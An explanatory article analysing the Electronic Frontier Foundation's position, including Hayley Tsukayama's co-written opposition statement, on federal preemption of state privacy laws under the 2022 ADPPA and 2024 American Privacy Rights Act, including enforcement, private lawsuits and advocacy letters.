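# Hayley Tsukayama and EFF on the American Privacy Rights Act and federal preemption

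## Federal preemption and EFF's position before 2024

In 2024 the United States Congress considered the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), a national privacy bill that would have overridden many state privacy laws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a San Francisco nonprofit that campaigns on digital rights, first asked for changes and then opposed the bill. Hayley Tsukayama co-wrote the statement of opposition. According to her EFF biography, she covered consumer technology for The Washington Post for nearly eight years before joining EFF, where she is now Director of State Affairs. She works mainly on state legislation but also argues for privacy law at the national level.

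The dispute over APRA was largely about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. EFF had worked out its position two years earlier, when Congress was debating a similar bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA).

### How preemption works

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so a valid federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can leave courts to work out where the conflicts lie, or it can write an express preemption clause that identifies the state laws it wants to displace. The Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that the scope of such a clause depends heavily on its wording. A clause that preempts state laws "related to" a subject is broader than one that preempts state laws "covered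 by" the federal statute, because under the "covered by" wording courts ask whether the federal provisions "substantially subsume" the subject of the state law.

In a 1993 case that shows the difference, a widow sued after a train killed her husband at a crossing. The Supreme Court held that federal speed limits covered train speed, which ended her state-law claim that the train was going too fast. Her claim about inadequate warning devices survived because the federal rules on signs had not taken over that subject. Both ADPPA and APRA used the "covered by" wording and included savings clauses, which list kinds of state law that Congress means to leave alone.

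Courts have traditionally presumed that a federal statute does not displace state law, at least in fields that states have long regulated, unless that was Congress's "clear and manifest purpose". An express preemption clause weakens this presumption, because courts use the presumption to infer what Congress wanted and the clause is direct evidence of it. In 2016 the Supreme Court suggested that the presumption does not apply in express preemption cases, but lower courts disagree about how far that goes. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, found four federal appeals courts that had dropped the presumption for express clauses and one that still applied it in areas of traditional state regulation.

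Federal preemption can set a floor, which is a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which forbids them to go further. The usual example of a floor is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the 1996 law behind the federal rules on medical privacy. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which administers those rules, calls them a "Federal floor" in *Does the HIPAA Privacy Rule preempt state laws?* The rules override contrary state laws, except state privacy laws that are "more stringent". For example, a state law that let patients see their medical records sooner than the federal rule does would survive because it gives patients more, as HHS explains in *How do I know if a state law is "more stringent"?* If a state allowed a longer wait, clinics would still have to meet the federal deadline. Texas has used this freedom to regulate almost anyone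 who obtains health information, a much larger group than HIPAA covers.

A single federal statute can set a floor for some state rules and a ceiling for others. The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) explains that under the federal pesticide law, states may generally regulate pesticides more strictly than the federal government but may not impose different labeling requirements. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held, 7-2, that the labeling clause also bars state-law suits over a missing cancer warning when federal regulators have approved the label without one. A ceiling can therefore block lawsuits by injured people as well as new state statutes.

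The other main dispute over the privacy bills was about the private right of action, which lets individuals, and not only regulators, sue a company that breaks a law. Most state comprehensive privacy laws leave enforcement to the attorney general. California's lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA), which requires consent to collect biometric data such as fingerprints, gives individuals a much broader right to sue.

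### EFF's objections to the 2022 bill

On July 20, 2022, the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 53-2 to send ADPPA to the full House. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022), the bill would have limited companies to data reasonably necessary for a requested service or for one of seventeen permitted purposes. It would have let people see, correct and delete their data and, starting two years after enactment, sue over some violations. In exchange, it would have preempted state laws "covered by" its provisions, except for sixteen categories of state law and a few individual statutes, including BIPA.

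EFF published two critical posts that month. Its first response to the committee vote described several faults in the bill, including its limits on private lawsuits. People could not sue over violations of the bill's central rule, data minimization, which restricts companies to the data they need. Most adults also had no protection from forced arbitration, in which a contract clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. AT&T had used such a clause to escape EFF's own lawsuit over customers' location data.

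The other post, EFF's *Federal Preemption of State Privacy Law Hurts Everyone*, dealt only with preemption. Tsukayama made the same case on July 28 in public comments at an online meeting of the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's privacy law. The Nexus of Privacy's *Is there an elephant in the Zoom room?* records her appearance and the agency board's unanimous vote to oppose the bill.

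EFF began with existing law, writing that the bill would preempt all five comprehensive state privacy statutes (California, Virginia, Colorado, Utah and Connecticut), privacy rights in state constitutions, and rules for businesses such as broadband providers and data brokers. This seems right for the core of the five statutes. Even supporters of the bill accepted that it would displace California's opt-out from data sales. But the narrower "covered by" wording and the savings clauses would have left more state law in force than EFF's account suggests.

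EFF also argued that federal privacy laws normally set a floor that states can exceed, and gave HIPAA and the Fair Credit Reporting Act as examples. The credit reporting law is a poor example because Congress added a strong preemption provision to it in 1996, to avoid what supporters of preemption call a patchwork of differing state laws that a company must follow at once. Courts have since read that provision narrowly, but the law still preempts considerably more than HIPAA does.

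EFF also argued that a strong statute in one state encourages legislators elsewhere. It wrote that BIPA had prompted biometric privacy laws in Texas, Washington and New York City, followed by attempts in Maine, Maryland and Montana. ADPPA would have let Illinois keep its law but stopped other jurisdictions from passing an identical one, although EFF's other post acknowledged an exception for face recognition. The example is less encouraging than it first appears, because EFF itself called the Illinois law "by far the strongest" of the group, which means no imitation had matched it in fourteen years. Weak laws can spread too. *Fragmented Data Privacy Laws* (2025) argues that without a national law, technology lobbyists turn to particular states for rules that suit the industry.

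EFF's third concern was that preemption would keep states from responding to new technology. It dated the last comparable chance to pass a federal privacy law to 2011, before the Apple Watch, TikTok, Slack and Zoom. If Congress acts only once a decade, its rules would have to cover products that did not exist when it wrote them. This argument is the most durable of the four because it would hold even if ADPPA were an excellent bill.

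EFF's last argument was that preemption would remove the pressure states put on large technology companies. These companies had fought privacy laws at every level, EFF wrote, and had only recently shown some openness to a federal one "because of activity in the states".

### The case for preemption

The other side's most immediate argument was that the floor EFF wanted would lose ADPPA votes. In committee, Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to create such a floor by saving any state law that protected consumers more than ADPPA did. Only California members voted for it. Jan Schakowsky, a Democratic co-sponsor of the bill, called the idea "a poison pill", and Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?*, a detailed defense of the bill, predicted that it would lose the Republican votes and perhaps some Democratic ones. Earlier bills had tended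 to stall on preemption and the private right of action, and ADPPA had got as far as it did by trading one for the other. This shows only that preemption may have been necessary to pass a law, not that it is good policy. EFF did not explain in its posts where the votes for a floor would come from.

Brookings also argued that a floor is hard to operate when the federal law is comprehensive, unlike HIPAA, which covers a single sector. With two broad statutes, a court or an agency has to decide which gives "greater" protection, either provision by provision or overall, and the law must specify which body makes that decision. Jessica Rich, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, said that floor preemption "sounds good but it can be unmanageable in practice".

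In 2022, 45 states had no privacy law of their own, and EFF agreed that their residents would benefit from a federal baseline. Many advocates thought Californians would benefit too. New America's Open Technology Institute, a policy group, published a table in which it judged ADPPA superior to California's law in both substance and scope. The bill limited companies to a list of permitted purposes for using data, while California allowed any purpose they disclosed. It also required companies to get consent before sharing sensitive data, where California let people opt out, and it included civil rights protections that California's privacy law lacked. In a separate comparison cited by Brookings, three advocacy groups rated ADPPA stronger on 14 of 25 points, California's law stronger on two, and the rest roughly equal.

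California officials disagreed that ADPPA was stronger than the state's law. Ashkan Soltani, the state agency's executive director, told the July meeting that this was his staff's expert opinion, and one speaker pointed out that the bill lacked California's planned right to opt out of automated decisions. Neither side was neutral, since the agency stood to lose much of its power to make rules and New America and its allies were campaigning for the bill. The comparisons favor ADPPA on the texts as they stood in 2022, but they don't resolve EFF's point about the future. The last row of New America's own table supports that point, showing that California can add protections to its law but that under ADPPA "only Congress" could.

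The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has also argued for a single rule on the grounds that a patchwork of state laws would confuse consumers and be "potentially impossible" for small firms to comply with. AEI's *A federal privacy law must face the tradeoffs* argues more modestly that any privacy law imposes costs, and that a single national standard would make them more predictable.

### Solove and Tene

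Two privacy lawyers debated preemption publicly in the summer of 2022. One of them, Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, wrote *A Faustian Bargain* for the blog of his training company, TeachPrivacy. He gave ADPPA a B+ but doubted that it was good for privacy. He asked readers to imagine that Congress had passed a preemptive privacy law in 2000. That law would almost certainly have lacked the rights to delete data and to move it between services, and Congress would probably never have updated it. The main federal statute on electronic communications privacy dates from 1986, and repeated attempts to overhaul it have failed. On concerns about a patchwork of state laws, Solove noted that states had not passed many health privacy laws after HIPAA, because a strong federal law gives them little reason to add to it. As a compromise, he suggested that preemption expire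 after five to ten years unless Congress renewed it.

Omer Tene, of the law firm Goodwin Procter, replied on Twitter that he was "genuinely puzzled". He argued that Solove was turning down a good law because it might be out of date in twenty years, when the alternative was to have no federal law to update. He wrote that ADPPA "blows every one of the state laws out of the water".

In a second TeachPrivacy post, which quotes Tene's tweets, Solove conceded that the state laws were weak and that ADPPA was much stronger. But he added that federal courts often dismiss privacy suits when the plaintiff cannot prove a concrete harm, so ADPPA's right to sue might exist "in theory only", whereas Illinois courts hear BIPA cases without such proof. He also did not expect attorneys general in states indifferent to privacy to start enforcing a federal law. Finally, he stressed that ADPPA could close off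 the ballot initiative as a route to stronger privacy law. California's legislature passed its 2018 law to head off a popular vote, and voters strengthened it in 2020. Tene answered that amending an existing law might be no harder than passing one from scratch, which Congress had failed to do for fifty years.

Tene's replies, as Solove quotes them, don't address the expiry clause or the trouble with federal courts. The second omission matters more, because the bill's supporters had obtained the right to sue in return for preemption. Solove never showed how a bill without permanent preemption could pass. His evidence that Congress is too slow to update privacy laws also supports passing the bill, since such a Congress is unlikely to produce a better one if this one fails. He thought the disagreement depended on how good people believe current privacy laws are and how much they trust Congress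 to improve them. He described himself as ambivalent and said he would have supported the bill with a temporary preemption clause.

House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, said in August 2022 that ADPPA "must continue to protect Californians" and that states must be able to respond to changes in technology. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to the bill's "major enforcement holes". Its sponsors hoped for a vote after the November elections, but Pelosi did not bring it to the floor, and it died when that Congress ended in January 2023.

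## April 2024: the draft bill and the changes EFF asked for

On Sunday, April 7, 2024, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican, released a discussion draft of APRA. Both were from Washington State, and each chaired the committee responsible for privacy law in her chamber. McMorris Rodgers had sponsored ADPPA, while Cantwell had objected to its enforcement provisions. According to Axios' *Inside the CMR-Cantwell data privacy bill* (2024), congressional aides told reporters that they had no target date for introducing the bill. Outside groups had time to ask for changes to the draft.

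### What the draft would have required

Like ADPPA, the draft's central rule was data minimization. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (2024) allowed a company to collect, use, keep or transfer personal data only as far as was "necessary, proportionate, and limited" to provide something the person had requested, to send a message the person would reasonably expect, or to serve one of fifteen permitted purposes. These included preventing fraud, complying with other laws, market research, and using non-sensitive data for targeted advertising to people who had not opted out. The draft exempted businesses with annual revenue of up to $40 million if they handled the data of no more than 200,000 people (apart from payment records) and did not sell it.

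The draft set stricter rules for eighteen categories of sensitive data, including health information, private messages and any location precise to within 1,850 feet. A company needed a person's express consent before transferring such data to a third party, unless a permitted purpose applied. For biometric and genetic data, it generally needed consent even to collect the data.

The bill would also have let people see, correct, delete and export the data a company held about them. The Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024) describes further rules for data brokers, companies that make much of their money from data about people they have no direct dealings with. Brokers would have had to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which would have run a "Do Not Collect" mechanism covering all of them. The mechanism would not have erased data that brokers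 already held, and some commentators also wanted people to be able to have that data deleted with a single request.

### The preemption clause

In return, the draft would have displaced most state law on the same subjects. No state could "adopt, maintain, enforce, or continue in effect" any law or rule "covered by the provisions of this Act". This would have stopped legislatures from passing new privacy laws on subjects that APRA covered, and state agencies from enforcing existing ones.

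Under the clause, a court would first decide whether APRA covered the subject of a state rule. If it did, the rule would be preempted unless it belonged to one of sixteen categories the draft preserved. These included general consumer protection law, civil rights law, tort law, and state rules on wiretapping, data breach notices, health privacy and the privacy of employees and students. Several exceptions preserve "provisions of laws", so a state statute could survive in part. If a statute protected medical records and also let people opt out of data sales, only the medical provisions would survive.

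The exceptions were wide enough that Loeb & Loeb (2024), a law firm, expected much existing privacy litigation to continue, including suits under wiretapping laws. They were also imprecise, and the Congressional Research Service foresaw lawsuits over which state laws they covered and whether states could still regulate the small businesses that APRA exempted. A separate provision preserved "any statute creating a remedy for civil relief". Read literally, it could have preserved some state privacy laws that the main clause displaced, as long as they let people sue.

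ADPPA would have preserved BIPA and a few other state statutes. APRA would instead have written some of their remedies into federal law, as they stood on January 1, 2024. Plaintiffs could have claimed BIPA's remedies if the violation occurred mainly in Illinois, and Californians could have claimed their state's remedies for data breaches.

### EFF's response

EFF published its response, *Americans Deserve More Than the Current American Privacy Rights Act*, in mid-April. *Op-ed* (2024), an April 19 notice from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), names EFF staff attorney Mario Trujillo as the response's author. It does not mention Tsukayama, who signed EFF's later statement of opposition.

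EFF welcomed many of the draft's protections and was glad that Congress had returned to privacy after a year of internet bills that EFF considered censorship. It asked Congress to amend the bill, not drop it. But its first request, as in 2022, was for a federal floor, which would have undone the bargain behind the draft. EFF repeated arguments from 2022 and added that APRA would stop legislators in Washington, the sponsors' home state, from banning behavioral advertising or letting residents sue companies that collect more data than they need. EFF was probably right about advertising, which APRA itself regulated. Its claim about lawsuits is less certain because of the bill's provision on civil remedies, which EFF did not discuss.

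EFF also warned that states would lose their protections for biometric data, location data and the signals that browsers send to refuse ad tracking. The draft had no exception for any of these. EFF added that APRA would displace federal limits on what phone companies may do with customers' records, and the Congressional Research Service agreed that the bill would displace most privacy requirements in the Communications Act.

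The post also made several narrower requests. The draft exempted companies that handled data on a government's behalf, and EFF feared that brokers selling location or biometric data to agencies would claim this exemption, as the face recognition company Clearview AI had tried to do under a similar one in Illinois. The exemption covered a company only while it acted as the government's service provider, so a broker selling its own database would have had a weak claim to it. EFF still wanted Congress to settle the question. It also wanted the government to need a court order or warrant to obtain data from companies, while the draft accepted an administrative subpoena. EFF asked Congress to add immigration status, union membership, employment history and personal relationships to the list of sensitive data, which the draft already allowed the FTC to extend. It objected that the draft let companies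 use "de-identified" data however they liked, because such data can often still be linked to particular people. It also asked for a ban on selling data from loyalty programs, which in its view press people to give up their privacy in exchange for benefits.

### Enforcement by individuals

EFF called the draft's private right of action "a half-measure". Austin Mooney, a partner at the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, viewed it more favorably. Bloomberg Tax's *Federal Privacy Bill Poses Enforcement Questions for Litigators* (2024) quotes him calling it "stronger than anything we're seeing on the state level right now", except perhaps California's right to sue over data breaches. He was presumably comparing it with the comprehensive state privacy laws, few of which let individuals sue at all, so the two views are compatible.

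The draft let individuals sue a company that transferred their sensitive data or took their fingerprints without consent, ignored a request to delete data, refused an opt-out, retaliated against people for using their rights, discriminated, or suffered a data breach through poor security. EFF complained that individuals could not sue over violations of the general data minimization rule. The FTC and state attorneys general could still enforce that rule, and the attorneys general could seek damages on behalf of residents.

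The sponsors do not appear to have explained the omission. ADPPA had the same gap, and the Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, had described limiting lawsuits to particular provisions as one possible compromise. The omission was most likely one of the concessions made to win Republican support. It also had a practical justification, since a court can easily establish whether a company ignored a deletion request, but whether the company collected more data than was "proportionate" is a matter of judgment, and the FTC had yet to write its guidance. However, the omission would have left enforcement of the bill's most ambitious rule dependent on the budgets and priorities of public agencies. Butler and Fitzgerald (2024) wrote in *Experts Provide Early Analysis of the American Privacy Rights Act* that their group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, would focus on the strength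 and enforceability of the minimization rules.

Even lawsuits that the draft allowed could be forced into arbitration. People could avoid an arbitration clause only if the claim involved someone under 18 or alleged a "substantial privacy harm". This meant a financial loss of at least $10,000, or physical or mental harm that involved medical treatment, physical injury, discrimination or a "highly offensive intrusion" on a reasonable person's expectations of privacy. Arbitration had been a sticking point for Cantwell in 2022, according to IAPP's *Top takeaways from the draft American Privacy Rights Act*. An earlier draft of hers had set the financial threshold at $1,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Companies Couldn't Force Arbitration Under Draft Bill*. EFF's summary of the rule was accurate, although the phrase about offensive intrusion might have let more cases into court than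 the summary suggests.

Other limits reduced the value of a lawsuit. APRA did not ban class action waivers, contract terms in which customers give up the right to sue as a group. Courts could award actual damages (losses the plaintiff can prove), legal fees and orders to stop the violation. Statutory damages, which are fixed by law and owed without proof of loss, were available only through the Illinois and California provisions. Individuals also had to sue in federal court, which raised Solove's concern about proving a concrete harm. EFF wanted Congress to ban the waivers, provide statutory damages and allow suits in state court. It had read the draft correctly, apart from the Illinois and California exceptions.

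EFF was less accurate about the cure period, the time a company has to fix a violation after being caught. It wrote that companies could cure violations "rather than face a lawsuit". Under the House Energy and Commerce Committee's text, a person generally had to give 30 days' notice before suing, but a cure blocked only a request for an injunction, a court order to stop or undo the violation. The person could still sue for damages after the 30 days.

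Others read the bill the same way. *Investigating the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (2024), by the technology trade association NetChoice, counted a right to cure before damages claims among the bill's good points. The Congressional Research Service's first summary also described the cure period as applying to lawsuits in general, but its May 31 update limited the period to injunctions. The error matters less than it might seem, because someone who has lost no money has little to ask for except an injunction.

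### An example: the weather app

Suppose Congress had passed the April draft unchanged. A 35-year-old woman in Ohio learns that her weather app has recorded her precise location every few minutes for two years, although it needs her location only when she checks the forecast. She has lost no money, and the company has not shared her data with anyone. The app's terms require arbitration and forbid class actions. The company earns well over $40 million a year, so the small business exemption does not apply.

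The company has probably broken the law, since a forecast does not require constant tracking and no permitted purpose obviously fits. But she cannot sue over the tracking, because individuals cannot enforce the data minimization rule. She can complain to the FTC or to Ohio's attorney general. She can also tell the company to delete her data and sue if it refuses. She could also have sued if it had sold her location history without her consent.

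Now suppose Congress had made one change, letting individuals enforce data minimization. She gives the company 30 days' notice. It deletes the excess records, cuts back its tracking and promises in writing not to do it again, which rules out an injunction. She can still claim damages for the past two years, but the company invokes its arbitration clause. To stay in court, as an adult who has lost less than $10,000, she has to allege that the tracking caused her mental harm and was a highly offensive intrusion. This might work if the records revealed visits to a clinic. Otherwise her case goes to an arbitrator.

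If she stays in court, it must be a federal court, where the company can argue that she has suffered no concrete harm. If she wins that argument too, she can recover only actual damages, which are close to nothing. A million other users may have the same complaint, but the waiver prevents them from suing together. The court could order the company to pay her legal fees if she won, but few lawyers would take the case on those odds.

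EFF's requests would have removed each of these obstacles, but they only work well together. Access to state courts does not help her if an arbitration clause keeps her out of every court, and a class action gains little if each member's damages are zero. The full set would have given her a strong case, but also exposed companies to very large claims. With statutory damages of $1,000 each, a million users who had lost no money could claim $1 billion. EFF did not propose an amount or discuss whether the law should cap the total.

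### Replies from ITIF and Consumer Reports

The prospect of such claims was one reason the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, wanted to move the bill in the opposite direction. ITIF's *Review of the Proposed American Privacy Rights Act* (2024), published on April 12, called the draft a reasonable compromise in many respects but asked Congress to remove the private right of action. ITIF hoped the draft's limits on lawsuits would deter frivolous ones, but thought it would be cheaper to leave enforcement to the FTC and the states, which it considered "more than capable." It pointed to multimillion-dollar cases under BIPA and objected that Illinois and California would get special treatment.

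The BIPA cases show that private lawsuits can be expensive, but ITIF gave no evidence, from those cases or elsewhere, that regulators can enforce privacy law alone. Under ITIF's proposal, the weather app's user could not sue even if the company ignored her request to delete her data.

ITIF also argued that data minimization limits innovation because it gives companies less data to use and share. It gave no example, and the rule was not among the three provisions it asked Congress to change. It was more worried about a central mechanism for opting out of all data transfers at once, which the FTC would have had to set up within two years. ITIF expected people to use it without considering the effects, and predicted that websites and apps would lose advertising revenue and have to show more ads or start charging.

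ITIF wanted Congress to close the exceptions to preemption because it thought they defeated the purpose of a single national standard. The Congressional Research Service records a similar complaint from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. EFF was asking for weaker preemption, while business groups already thought the draft's version was too weak.

Consumer Reports, a consumer advocacy group, was closer to EFF but undecided. In *Unclear Protections in the American Privacy Rights Act Not Worth Broad Preemption*, its director of technology policy, Justin Brookman (2024), described himself as "very torn". He had worked for a federal law for years and thought that parts of APRA, including the right to sue and the ban on retaliation, would greatly improve on existing state laws. EFF insisted that federal law set only a minimum that states could exceed, but Brookman was willing to consider preemption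 if the federal law was clear and "far stronger than existing state protections". He thought APRA did not yet meet that standard, partly because state laws had improved since 2022 and partly because he could not work out what some of the bill's provisions meant.

Brookman's main example was online advertising. The draft allowed targeted advertising with ordinary data unless a person opted out. But it classed a person's browsing history across different websites as sensitive data, which companies needed consent to transfer. Brookman could not tell whether such a transfer also had to satisfy the data minimization rule. If it did, he found it hard to see how advertising based on browsing history could ever be legal. He would have welcomed that result, but it did not fit the draft's definition of targeted advertising. If it did not, sensitive data would have had a weaker rule than ordinary data,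 and the bill might have allowed advertising that ADPPA prohibited. He also suspected that companies would label their advertising partners "service providers" and continue as before.

Brookman found the draft weaker than existing law on changes to privacy policies. The draft would have let a company apply new terms to data it already held, as long as it tried to notify people and let them opt out. Existing consumer protection law requires their express permission.

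These ambiguities complicate EFF's case on enforcement. If a specialist could not tell what the data minimization rule required of advertisers, companies would have struggled too, and neither side could have predicted the outcome of lawsuits with statutory damages. Clearer drafting might have made EFF's demands easier to accept. The ambiguities also strengthen the argument against preemption, because only Congress could have corrected them. Brookman noted that Congress had been trying to pass a privacy law for nearly twenty-five years, while California updated its own every year.

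Still, all the witnesses at a House committee hearing on April 17 agreed that the draft was the "best chance" of getting a comprehensive privacy law, according to the Congressional Research Service. Consumer Reports eventually opposed APRA because, as it told a congressional working group the next year, the bill would have locked in an imperfect standard and stopped states from acting for their own residents (Consumer Reports, 2025).

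## May and June 2024: EFF moves to opposition

The sponsors revised APRA twice before introducing it. According to ITIF's *How to Improve the American Privacy Rights Act* (2024), they released the first revision shortly before May 23, when a House subcommittee approved the bill and sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee. They released the second on June 20. On June 25, McMorris Rodgers introduced the bill as H.R. 8818 with three co-sponsors, including Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat. By then EFF had told Congress that it opposed the bill.

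### The May and June drafts

The May draft added a "Delete My Data" mechanism that would let people ask every registered data broker to delete their data, and banned targeted advertising to anyone under 17. According to the Congressional Research Service, the draft left the preemption clause unchanged.

It also kept rules on AI. *American Privacy Rights Act Advances with Significant Revisions*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, explains that large companies had to assess algorithms they used for "consequential decisions", a narrower trigger than the April draft's "consequential risk of harm". The assessments had to describe an algorithm's design, purpose and training data, and the company's steps to prevent bias and other harms, according to IAPP's *How APRA could affect AI*. People could opt out of such algorithms, and another provision barred companies from using personal data to discriminate.

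The June 20 draft dropped all of these rules. IAPP's *A view from DC* says it was too early to be sure why, but notes that Politico had just reported serious opposition to the bill among House Republican leaders. Axios' *What's changed in the American Privacy Rights Act* (2024) suggests the cuts may have been meant to satisfy Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, who wanted nothing in the bill that could count as AI regulation. The new draft also exempted data that stays on a person's own device. David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law called this a "massive loophole" that would grow as devices became able to process more data themselves.

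The House Energy and Commerce Committee's June version of H.R. 8818 made one real concession on preemption by letting states pass any law that gave children or teens "greater protection" than APRA did. EFF wanted this kind of federal floor for everyone, but the bill provided it only for minors. A state could have banned the sale of teenagers' location data, but the same ban for adults would have been open to challenge. Courts would have had to decide which protections were "greater", a difficulty that Brookings had raised in 2022 and that the sponsors evidently thought manageable.

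The right to sue became slightly weaker. People would now have to give 60 days' notice before suing for actual damages, up from 30, and a court could dismiss the case if the plaintiff's lawyer had not given notice. Companies would also have 60 days to cure a violation to avoid an injunction. The other limits on lawsuits that EFF had criticized in April remained. For the weather app's user, the changes would mainly have meant a longer wait. *APRA Changes Provoke Criticism Ahead of Committee Markup* (Kennedy, 2024) reports that Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP thought the enforcement provisions had survived largely intact.

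### The statement by Tsukayama and McKinney

Tsukayama, then EFF's Associate Director of Legislative Activism, wrote EFF's statement of opposition with India McKinney, a colleague who had worked for more than ten years as a congressional staffer. They refer to a letter of June 17 and describe the bill as not yet introduced, so the statement must date from the week or so before June 25.

They opposed the bill mainly because it would preempt state laws. They wrote that federal privacy law "should not roll back state privacy protections" and that there was no reason to trade strong state laws for weaker national ones. They added that the companies complaining about a patchwork of laws had repeatedly worked to kill strong privacy bills in the states. They still encouraged the sponsors to improve the bill.

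Supporters answered, as they had in 2022, that no bill could pass without preempting state laws. APRA would also have benefited residents of states without strong privacy laws, at least at first. About two-thirds of states had no comprehensive privacy law at the time, and StateScoop's *The American Privacy Rights Act could undercut state privacy efforts* (2024) cites a report that found most of the existing laws ineffective because they lacked data minimization rules.

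Tsukayama and McKinney also wrote that later drafts had "only deepened" EFF's concerns, without saying how. That claim is hard to support on preemption, since the May draft changed nothing there and the June draft gave states more freedom to protect minors. It is easier to support on enforcement, but they did not mention private lawsuits, a large part of EFF's criticism in April. For details, EFF referred readers to two letters it had signed that month.

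### The ACLU letter

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) led the June 17 letter, *Local, State, and National Advocacy Concerns with APRA's Approach to Preemption* (2024), which more than fifty groups signed, including EFF and Consumer Reports. The groups expressed "strong opposition" to the bill's preemption of state law, but said that many of them were "not taking a stance on APRA" as a whole, partly because it contained significant protections against discrimination. EFF's opposition therefore went further than the letter's. Three days later, the sponsors removed those protections, which had been one reason for the other groups to stay neutral.

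The signers went through state laws one by one, checking where each was stricter than the May draft and whether any exception would save it. They concluded cautiously that APRA "could potentially preempt" dozens of stronger laws, that courts would decide case by case, and that the uncertainty would itself be harmful. In its statement, EFF turned this into a warning that APRA "would preempt" dozens of stronger laws. Three of the examples show how much the difference matters.

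The signers counted three situations in which Illinois's BIPA lets a company disclose biometric data: when the person consents, when the disclosure completes a financial transaction the person authorized, and when a law, warrant or judicial subpoena requires it. They counted seven in APRA, including mergers, administrative subpoenas and broad public safety purposes. BIPA also sets a three-year limit on keeping the data, while APRA would have let companies keep it for nine broad purposes.

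APRA covered biometric data and had no exception for BIPA, so the signers were probably right that it would have displaced most of the Illinois rules. But they did not mention the provision that kept BIPA's remedies. Under that provision, a shopper in Chicago could still have claimed statutory damages from a store that scanned her face without consent. BIPA might also have continued to protect workers, because the bill excluded employee information and preserved state laws about it.

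The count of seven was also soon out of date, because the June draft required consent for all collection of biometric data and allowed companies to process or transfer it without consent only for warrants, legal claims and other legal obligations. IAPP thought the sponsors might have been trying to match BIPA. By late June, Illinois would have lost less of its current protection than the letter implied, and the larger loss would have been its power to strengthen the law later.

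**Maine.** Maine's privacy law for internet service providers covers browsing history, app use, location and the content of communications. Providers may disclose this data only with consent, under a court order, or for a few other listed purposes, which do not include targeted advertising. APRA also applied to internet providers but allowed more kinds of sharing. None of its exceptions to preemption fit the Maine law well, since the one for consumer protection covered only laws "of general applicability" and the one for sector-specific laws excluded privacy laws. This is the best supported of the three examples, but the gap in protection was narrower than it looks, because the June draft barred targeted advertising based on sensitive data, a category that included profiles of people's activity across different websites.

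The Colorado AI Act, enacted in May, regulates AI used in consequential decisions such as hiring, housing and lending. The signers argued that APRA could preempt the Act's requirement for impact assessments. Colorado's assessments had to describe a system's purpose, data, training and testing, and APRA, which also required assessments for algorithms that make consequential decisions, dealt with all of these topics. A court could therefore find that APRA "covered" the Colorado requirement, which would then survive only under an exception, most likely the one for civil rights laws. But APRA's assessments addressed many kinds of harm besides discrimination, and the signers thought Colorado's did too, so a court might decide that the exception did not apply.

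The warning was a reasonable reading of the May draft, although its last step is debatable. Colorado's law mainly addresses discrimination by algorithms, so the state would have had a good argument that it was a civil rights law. APRA's assessments also applied only to "large data holders", companies with revenue above $250 million and a great deal of data, so Colorado could have argued that Congress had left smaller companies to the states.

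The argument that APRA would preempt Colorado's AI assessments no longer worked after the June draft, because APRA no longer required such assessments and so had no provision that could "cover" Colorado's. H.R. 8818 also gave its purpose as a uniform standard for "privacy and data security", with no mention of AI. A company could still have challenged parts of state AI rules that overlapped with what remained in the bill. For example, California's privacy agency was drafting rules that would let people see the personal information used in an automated decision, and APRA had its own right of access to personal data. But removing the AI provisions left states freer to regulate AI, even if Republican leaders had them removed to avoid regulating it.

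Tsukayama and McKinney nevertheless listed Colorado among the states whose laws APRA would preempt. They referred to "subsequent discussion drafts" in the plural, which suggests they were writing after June 20. If so, the example was already out of date when EFF published it.

The letter's warning about abortion and gender-affirming care also depended on wording that changed. California, Illinois and New York restrict what companies may give to out-of-state investigators, while APRA would have permitted such disclosures. The signers pointed out that investigators might ask for travel plans, text messages or search histories, which a court might not regard as "health information" under APRA's exception for health privacy. The May draft's exception for criminal laws did not cover these restrictions, because it applied only to laws "unrelated to data or data security". H.R. 8818 dropped this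 qualification, which might have preserved California's restrictions, because they are in its Penal Code.

### The data broker letter

EFF's other letter, *Opposition to the APRA as Drafted* (2024), went to McMorris Rodgers and Pallone on June 10. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a California advocacy group, led it, and Lee Tien, a senior staff attorney, signed for EFF. The five groups compared APRA with the California Delete Act, a 2023 law that EFF had helped pass. That law lets people use one request to ask all registered data brokers to delete their data.

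The groups welcomed APRA's new deletion mechanism but objected that only the individual could use it, "and not a third party on behalf of the individual". This would have excluded people who rely on help, such as an elderly parent whose daughter handles the paperwork or a stalking victim working with a charity. Earlier that year, a California bill would have added a similar restriction to the Delete Act, but its author withdrew it after a backlash. The groups suspected the industry was now trying the same thing in Congress, although their only evidence was the similar wording.

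They also found APRA weaker than California law on transparency. California requires brokers to disclose whether they sell reproductive health data, precise locations or data about minors, to publish figures on the requests they receive, and to undergo regular audits. These disclosures had already shown that nearly 90 registered brokers were selling location data. APRA required brokers only to describe the categories of data they handled.

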